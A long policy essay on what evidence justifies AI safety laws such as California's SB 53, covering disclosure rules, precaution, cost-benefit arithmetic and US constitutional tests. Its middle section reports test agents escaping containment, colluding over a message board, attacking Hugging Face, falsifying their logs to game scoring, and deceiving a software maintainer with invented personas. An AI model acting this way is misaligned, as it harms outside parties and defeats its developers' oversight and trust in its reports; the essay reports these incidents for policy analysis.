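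Researchers who disagree about how much evidence AI policy needs can still agree on some rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticized the article as vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The authors later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A duty to publish a safety plan is not highly committal, so both groups can support it. In 2025 Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm.

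That report uses the example of a nuclear weapon. Nobody needs to see one explode to know that it would do great damage. The example fits AI imperfectly, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what such a weapon would do, while Bommasani and colleagues concede that the science of evaluating AI is immature. A simulated AI attack is evidence, but much weaker than a physicist's calculation, so it more easily justifies asking a company questions than shutting down a product.

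Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. They include public registration of large models, reports on internal risk assessments, independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures and the US federal government only one, a national institute to study AI safety. SB 53 contains roughly six or seven. It does not require developers to register their models or undergo an independent assessment.

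Supporters of the state laws answer two objections from industry. The first is cost. Supporters reply that the biggest developers have already promised to take the most expensive measures. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second objection is that these voluntary commitments make a law unnecessary. One answer is that a company can abandon a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead, which is also when the public would most want to know about its safety tests.

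The other objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would first have to find the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from learning about the products it uses. This is a good reply unless legislators would pass stricter laws whatever the disclosures contain, as opponents may suspect of California's November 2026 proposals.

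### When reporting becomes a paper exercise

A more serious weakness of a duty to report is that it may achieve nothing. A company can publish a framework full of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and follow it fully without changing how it works. An understaffed office can file the reports unread. Legislators can then tell voters that they have dealt with AI risk. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars call this "transparency washing".

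Tobacco is the worst precedent. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, was a disclosure rule requiring packets to carry a single line warning that smoking may be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for that line over anything stronger, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. Bommasani and colleagues write that the weaker federal rules then preempted tougher state efforts. A disclosure law can therefore do harm if it replaces a better law.

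Experience with incident reports is mixed too. Doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials are overwhelmed with trivial reports. Even a well-designed system costs money to run. One estimate puts the cost of administering and reviewing mandatory federal reports on cyberattacks in the billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be far greater.

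They find that reporting works best when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem. In aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can describe a near miss to an agency that doesn't regulate them. AI developers have a similar common interest in some dangers, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards on every company's models. They have much less interest in reporting that their own model deceived them. SB 53 requires such a report only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and the company makes that judgement first.

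Disclosure is therefore much more useful when someone can check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend evaluation by independent outsiders, who are more numerous than a company's own testers and have no commercial reason to be lenient. Many developers' terms of service currently forbid the testing that safety researchers do, and in 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work. SB 53 relies mainly on whistleblowers and penalties for false statements, while the Illinois bill provides for an auditor, which is a more direct check.

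A duty to report can also change what a company writes down. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put product dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later show the document to a jury. Casper and colleagues cite a case that Ford lost after its staff had discussed risks in internal documents. Without a reporting rule, a careful company that investigates a danger creates evidence against itself that a careless company avoids. If every developer has to write a risk assessment, the careful company is no longer at that disadvantage, and courts can compare each company's precautions with its rivals'.

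The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the new AI transparency and reporting rules are too recent for anyone to judge their usefulness. SB 53 had been in force for only a month when the report came out.

### Slow legislatures

Leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Seat belts show how long the process can take. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimate that belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the past four decades, so each year of delay meant preventable deaths.

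Legislatures can move quickly after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, giving the government surveillance powers that Americans have argued about ever since. People who dislike heavy regulation should worry that if an AI disaster happens before legislators have thought about the subject, they may write the law in a few weeks, while the public is frightened.

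But slowness is also an argument against acting early, because a legislature that is slow to pass a law is usually slow to correct it. SB 53 and New York's act both identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers a question, so a threshold based on training may miss such a model. Large developers would still fall under SB 53 if they train any model above the threshold, so the gap matters most for newcomers.

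A legislature can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the details, as New York has done with its new office. It can also write conditional rules like the "if-then" commitments in many companies' safety frameworks, in which a company promises a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Legislators who disagree about whether models will ever be able to design a virus could still agree on what a developer must do if a model can.

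### Two warnings about other technologies

Several of the California report's examples of successful regulation do not really support the fifth premise. Car crashes had killed people for decades before anyone required seat belts. Builders arrived at modern building codes partly by trial and error, and some buildings collapsed along the way. These rules protect people from future accidents, but legislators wrote them after seeing many earlier ones. A better test is a technology that governments restricted when the harm was still only a prediction.

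Protecting the ozone layer is the clearest success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and manufacturers correctly argued that the theory was unproven. Oregon still passed a law banning CFC sprays in 1975, and federal agencies banned most of them nationwide in 1978.

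In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, far worse than models had predicted. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so nobody could undo the damage quickly. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases down. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that people looked for the damage because it had been predicted. A state had acted on the theory before it was proven right, three years before the federal government did.

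Oregon also had two advantages that California lacks. Molina and Rowland had described a specific chemical process that other scientists could test in a laboratory. And spray cans were easy to replace, so the ban would have done little harm if the chemists had been wrong.

In genetic engineering, scientists and governments acted before any harm had occurred. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they feared an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss precautions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for the research it funded. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further and temporarily halted the riskier experiments there.

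The feared epidemic never came. That alone does not show that the fear was mistaken, since the precautions might have prevented an epidemic. But the NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s, biologists performed far more of these experiments, and there was still no epidemic. The rules also hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to produce human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

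The false alarm did fairly little harm because the rules were easy to loosen. Scientists had helped to write them, and the NIH could revise them without an act of Congress. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so a few months' halt did no obvious lasting damage. If a legislature had passed a permanent ban on the same evidence in 1976, it could have delayed a generation of medicines.

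### Precaution that forbids everything

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Milder versions hold only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement, says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures". The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the strong version also isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

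Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a government forbidden to take any step that might cause harm could not permit a technology, ban it or do anything in between.

His objection is very strong against some proposals about AI. Suppose a state barred the release of any model until its developer had proved it safe. Computer scientists cannot yet give firm, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so the rule would amount to a ban. The ban might delay a cancer drug, or leave hospitals without software that finds their security flaws before criminals do. People could die as a result, so anyone who applied strong precaution consistently would have to forbid the ban as well as the release.

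Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a benefit they never received, and they worry more about plane crashes than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. They may also focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. All of this could apply to AI catastrophe, which is vivid and familiar from films.

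He still thinks governments may act before they have proof. He writes that a risk, "even a low one", may be enough to justify regulation, and he compares precaution to insurance. But he wants regulators to consider the risks on every side. That is good advice for AI but hard to follow, because the probabilities on every side are disputed. Nobody can say, for example, how many lives a delayed model would have saved. His objection is a weak one against SB 53, which bans nothing. The law fits the mild principle in the Rio Declaration, provided that its measures are cost-effective.

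### Small probabilities and the break-even point

Comparing a measure's price with the expected loss it prevents can show that it is cost-effective, but this method is unreliable when the assumed loss has no upper limit. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing $100 quadrillion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, which would seem to justify a substantial programme to prevent it. Yet nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion danger from an imaginary one. An opponent could also reply that the programme itself has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an even larger disaster, for instance by letting a hostile country build the decisive technology first.

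A legislature can avoid the trap by considering only losses of a realistic size that have a plausible cause. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that the law can be worth having even if AI never threatens humanity's survival.

Take an invented reporting rule that costs companies and the state $10 million a year in total. It pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point, or the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.01 points. No rule can remove more risk than there is, so the answer also depends on how likely the loss was to begin with:

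| Size of the loss | Cut needed in its yearly chance | Share of the risk to remove if the chance is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point | All of it | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| $10 billion | 0.1 points | One-tenth | All of it | Cannot break even |
| $100 billion | 0.01 points | One-hundredth | One-tenth | All of it |

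Someone who puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 should therefore support the rule if it would prevent a tenth of such disasters, but at 1 in 100,000 they should oppose it on these grounds even if it would prevent them all.

A duty to prevent harm needs a much stronger justification. If a licensing scheme cost $1 billion a year in delayed products and paperwork, it would have to cut the chance of the $100 billion loss by one percentage point to be worth it. That is possible only if the chance is at least 1 in 100 to start with. A legislator who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 can consistently vote for the reporting rule and against the licence.

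The reporting rule may be worth its cost even to a sceptic. Suppose the danger is not real, so the $1 billion scheme would be useless, but frightened legislators might adopt it anyway. If the companies' reports reduced the chance of that mistake by one percentage point in any given year, they would save an expected $10 million, which is what the rule costs.

These calculations all depend on how much harm a reporting rule prevents, and nobody has measured that for AI. If no one reads the companies' reports, the rule prevents nothing and wastes $10 million a year, however dangerous the models are.

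## Which predicted risks have been observed

Whether a safety law is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, and in 2026 the evidence for one kind of harm grew much stronger. When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, it was still only a forecast that an AI agent, a model that works through a long task with little supervision, might break into another organisation's computers without being told to. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had all reported agents attacking outsiders during tests.

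Nobody has reported a mass-casualty event caused by AI, and the evidence on biological weapons is mixed. Biased hiring software and chatbots that encourage self-harm are usually called present harms, but it is often hard to prove that the AI caused the injury.

### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first large incident with AI agents, which happened in July 2026. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave agents 898 very hard puzzles in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. 198 of the puzzles had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another and got onto the internet. Between about 9 and 13 July, without any human directing them to, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code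 on dozens of its servers, copied some private data and obtained passwords and other credentials.

The known damage was modest and fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents broke into four accounts on four public services in all, and that most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed.

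OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing is more worrying than the damage. One of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found out that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

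OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating part of the episode. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the puzzles. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make these false answers look legitimate. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

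### The cases that followed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents misbehaving in its own tests and described this in its *Incident Report*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases.

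| Disclosed | What happened | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026, by Anthropic | Three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April | One model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data; another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems |
| 4 August 2026, by AISI | In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | None found |
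| 9 September 2026, by Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | No worse than the first three cases, on a preliminary assessment |
| 9 October 2026, by Anthropic | Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got round restrictions on others, some of them run by US government agencies | "Minimal real-world impact" |

In the most serious British case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It observed that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people staying alert.

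The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions either. In June 2026, a claim that no Claude model had broken into a real company would have been false, but neither Anthropic nor the victims could have corrected it. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records. There may be many more incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

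The published figures give no useful estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. Agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of AISI's runs, while in its first search Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could conceivably have got online. AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

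### Poor containment or bad behaviour

Some security specialists think people have read too much into these cases. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent cheated to do what it was asked. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about an attacker.

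These hacking tests don't show that public chatbots are about to steal from banks. The testers had asked for hacking and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and controls that come with the public ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

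Anthropic at first took much the same view of its own cases. In July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It thought Claude had attacked real companies because it mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation six weeks later, after its researchers reran the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. They restarted the case from various points in the record and edited what the model saw to make the targets look more obviously real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, better evidence should have ended it sooner.

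Anthropic now faults its models for interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and for persisting with a task even when that could do harm. It found no sign that the models had aims of their own. None of them hid their actions or worked with other agents, but OpenAI's agents did both. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

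The October cases also weaken the claim that only hacking tests produce such behaviour. They were much less serious, but some occurred during Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude or on tasks that did not involve attacking anyone. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after the practice versions of the website failed to load.

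A developer that cannot keep a hacking agent inside a test has failed to control its model, whether the fault lies in the model or in the test environment, so a legislator does not have to decide between the two explanations. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens next, because a company can repair a faulty test environment much faster than it can learn to train a model that behaves well in every environment.

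### Help with biological weapons

The usual prediction is that AI will let people with little training make a biological weapon that previously required an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this prediction. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a real laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless material. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

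AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore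 makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but a modest one remains quite possible.

AI helped novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This is compatible with the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, because a model can tell a beginner what to do next without giving them the manual skill to do it. Hong and colleagues warn that written tests may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory. Their own trial may understate how much today's models help, because those models are more than a year newer than the ones it tested.

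Developers have since rated newer models as more dangerous. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

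These ratings are a company's judgements about what a model could help someone do, not observations of harm, and the company uses them to choose safeguards. There is some evidence that people have sought such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But trying to misuse a chatbot is far short of building a weapon, and there is still no publicly known biological attack in which AI's help was decisive.

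### How close misalignment is to catastrophe

An agent that cheats on a test could be an early sign of much worse behavior, or just a nuisance. The best outside assessment is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, and METR's best guess was that this was correct.

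METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that would weaken if models became more capable. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

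Sceptics can fairly cite METR's review as a finding of low risk from an organisation that takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. But the finding describes the risk in July, and Anthropic released a more capable model in November. Because the finding depends on the models' limited abilities, the risk has to be reassessed with every new model. METR could reach its view only because Anthropic showed it material that legislators and the public have not seen.

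### Biased decisions about jobs and loans

Critics of hiring software predicted that it would treat equally qualified applicants differently, and in at least one American case it did. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. One applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. Such direct proof of causation for a single person is rare. The company denied wrongdoing. Its software followed a simple age rule, so the case is weak evidence about modern AI.

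Researchers have tested language models for hiring bias by changing only the name on a CV. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models on more than 500 CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11%. But *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs, found that they gave women higher scores than similar men and gave Black men lower scores. The gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

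These experiments are strong evidence that the name affected the score, since nothing else differed, but they don't measure how many people have missed out on jobs. Estimating that would also require knowing which employers use which model and how much weight they give its ranking, which employers rarely publish. The two studies' results for women also differ, so a regulator cannot assume that bias in one model will appear in another.

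Using records of what borrowers paid, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States pay over $450 million more in mortgage interest each year than equally risky white borrowers. Online lenders that rely on algorithms had similar gaps to traditional lenders on one main type of mortgage and smaller gaps on some loans of another type. The harm is therefore real and large, but software did not create most of it and may sometimes have reduced it.

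### Chatbots and self-harm

The evidence on chatbots and self-harm consists mainly of individual cases. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the harm. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family is suing the company.

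In such cases the conversation logs can show what a chatbot wrote to a child in distress, but not what the child would have done otherwise, so the number of deaths that chatbots have caused is unknown. A company may still be to blame for a dangerous product, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, even if nobody can be sure that it changed the outcome.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. Most of them may have been suicidal before they opened the app, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

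Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. The chatbots generally handled the most and the least dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found a benefit from a purpose-built therapy chatbot. In that trial of 210 adults, people with depression who used the chatbot improved much more than people on a waiting list. But researchers monitored the chatbot closely and all the participants were adults, so the trial is little evidence that a companion app is safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

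No ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot drives children to suicide. Better evidence would require comparing large numbers of young users over time, probably with data that only the companies hold.

### What the two sides make of the record

Causation is clearer for the Hugging Face attack, a supposedly speculative risk, than for suicides linked to chatbots, a supposedly present harm. Logs of the attack record what the agents did almost action by action, so hardly anyone disputes that the agents caused the damage. Whether a chatbot caused a suicide is still in dispute. The suicides are the more severe harm, however, since families have lost children, while Hugging Face lost some data and a good deal of its staff's time.

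Supporters of early action argue that several steps towards a loss of control have now happened. Agents have left a closed test, cooperated without permission and falsified records without their developer noticing. A year earlier, each of these would have counted as an assumption. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and AISI sees "a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention". Plaintiffs and legislators have since cited the break-in.

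Sceptics reply that the disaster is still hypothetical. No agent in these incidents stayed out of its developer's control for long or injured anyone, and ordinary precautions limited the damage. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, and in Britain a careful person rejected the malicious code. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in resilience, as does the trouble Hugging Face had investigating the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters meant to stop attackers blocked the work, and the company had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

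AI agents have already taken small unauthorised actions, although nobody yet knows how common these are. No AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has occurred, and the new evidence makes some routes to one more plausible but doesn't establish how likely they are. The draft order's phrase "purely speculative" is harder to defend now than in November 2025, but a critic can still reasonably call the risk of catastrophe unproven.

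The White House also seems to be taking warning signs more seriously. The visa forms had hurt nobody, but Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites. Cross, writing for the small trade site Auton AI News, reports that a White House task force then told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately, and called the requirement "not optional".

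## How much evidence a state needs to pass a safety law

Under the US Constitution, a state does not have to wait for a harm to occur before passing a law to prevent it. How much evidence the state needs depends on what the law does. For most rules on how a business operates, a plausible guess about the danger is enough. Judges require more evidence if the law obstructs trade between states or forces companies to speak. Under the strictest test, the state loses whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

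SB 53's duty to publish information is easier to justify as policy than a ban, because it does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. But it can be harder to defend in court, because publishing is speech, and the First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say.

### Where speculation is enough

Judges apply rational-basis review to most business regulation, which means they uphold a law if a legislature could reasonably have thought it useful. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) shows how easily a law can pass this test. Congress generally required satellite-television operators that served several apartment blocks from one dish to get a local franchise, a kind of licence, if the blocks had different owners, but not if they had the same owner. Operators argued that this distinction was irrational.

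The Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The operators had to disprove every conceivable reason for the distinction, including ones Congress had never considered.

Under this test, a state can base a law on a speculative risk, as long as the speculation is rational. Even if the November 2025 order's account of California's evidence was correct, the statute would still have met the test. California's legislators had expert testimony and a report the governor had commissioned, which is far more than the test requires.

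The test is just as lenient about what a legislature chooses to cover. Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on large models because a small model might be as dangerous. That is a sensible criticism of a bill, but it is nearly useless in a rational-basis case because a legislature may deal with one part of a problem and leave the rest for later. SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue would almost certainly survive.

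Rational-basis review would probably also apply to SB 53's whistleblower protections. It might apply to much heavier rules, such as a ban on releasing models that fail a safety test, unless judges decided that building a model is itself a form of speech, as xAI argued in Colorado.

### Laws that burden trade between states

The dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting interstate trade, requires more evidence. A state that openly discriminates against out-of-state goods has to show that it has a legitimate purpose it could not achieve as well without discriminating. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), Maine met that test without showing that the harm it wanted to prevent had already happened.

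Maine banned imports of live baitfish. Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business there, arranged to import 158,000 golden shiners, and federal prosecutors charged him. Scientists testified that imported fish might bring parasites into Maine's waters, and that other species hidden in a shipment might disrupt its lakes' ecology. Nobody had a reliable way to inspect so many small fish.

The Supreme Court accepted that these risks were "imperfectly understood" and might "ultimately prove to be negligible". It agreed with the trial judge that Maine did not have to "sit idly by and wait until potentially irreversible environmental damage has occurred".

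That sentence is very useful to supporters of AI safety laws, but Maine had more than a suspicion. Three experts explained how the damage would happen and why a milder rule would not prevent it. No one had quantified the danger, and it had no precedent in Maine, but its cause was specific and testable.

Iowa lost a similar argument in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). It had banned 65-foot double-trailer trucks that neighbouring states allowed, and defended the ban as a safety measure. After a 14-day trial, the judge found that the doubles were as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa permitted. Trucking companies had to drive around the state or use smaller trucks, so they drove more miles and could expect more accidents. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, said courts should not second-guess a state's safety reasons unless those reasons are "illusory", and concluded that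 Iowa's were. Two more justices voted against Iowa because they thought its real aim was to send through traffic elsewhere.

The truckers won because they could produce accident statistics. Someone trying to show that SB 53's benefits are illusory would have no comparable data, because hardly anyone has studied whether published safety frameworks prevent accidents. The lack of data would probably help California in an interstate commerce case.

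The Supreme Court has also made it harder to challenge a state law on the ground that it regulates the whole country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states. They disagreed about weighing the farmers' costs against the benefits to Californians. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them on that point, thought judges were badly placed to do it, because "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

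xAI nevertheless tried the argument against Colorado. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* reports its complaint that the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, since xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. Pig farmers in Iowa could have said much the same about California.

SB 53 is less open to challenge than either the baitfish ban or the truck ban. It treats developers alike wherever they are based. Several of the biggest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in California, so the law is unlikely to be an attempt to protect the state's own industry.

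### When a law makes companies speak

A First Amendment challenge is the most serious legal threat to SB 53. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for laws that make companies disclose information. The choice of test often decides the case, and judges disagree about when each one applies.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for leaving that out. Under the ruling, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Ohio did not need a survey to prove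 that people would misunderstand the advertisement, because the risk that they would was obvious.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to meet. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no medical licence. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that even under *Zauderer*, a disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". California lost because it had produced nothing to suggest that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics.

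That wording is close to the draft order's "purely speculative suspicion", and here, unlike in a rational-basis case, a court can strike down a law because the harm it addresses is too speculative. But a harm can be "potentially real" before it has happened, so a credible account of how it could occur might be enough, particularly as Thomas added that the Court was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

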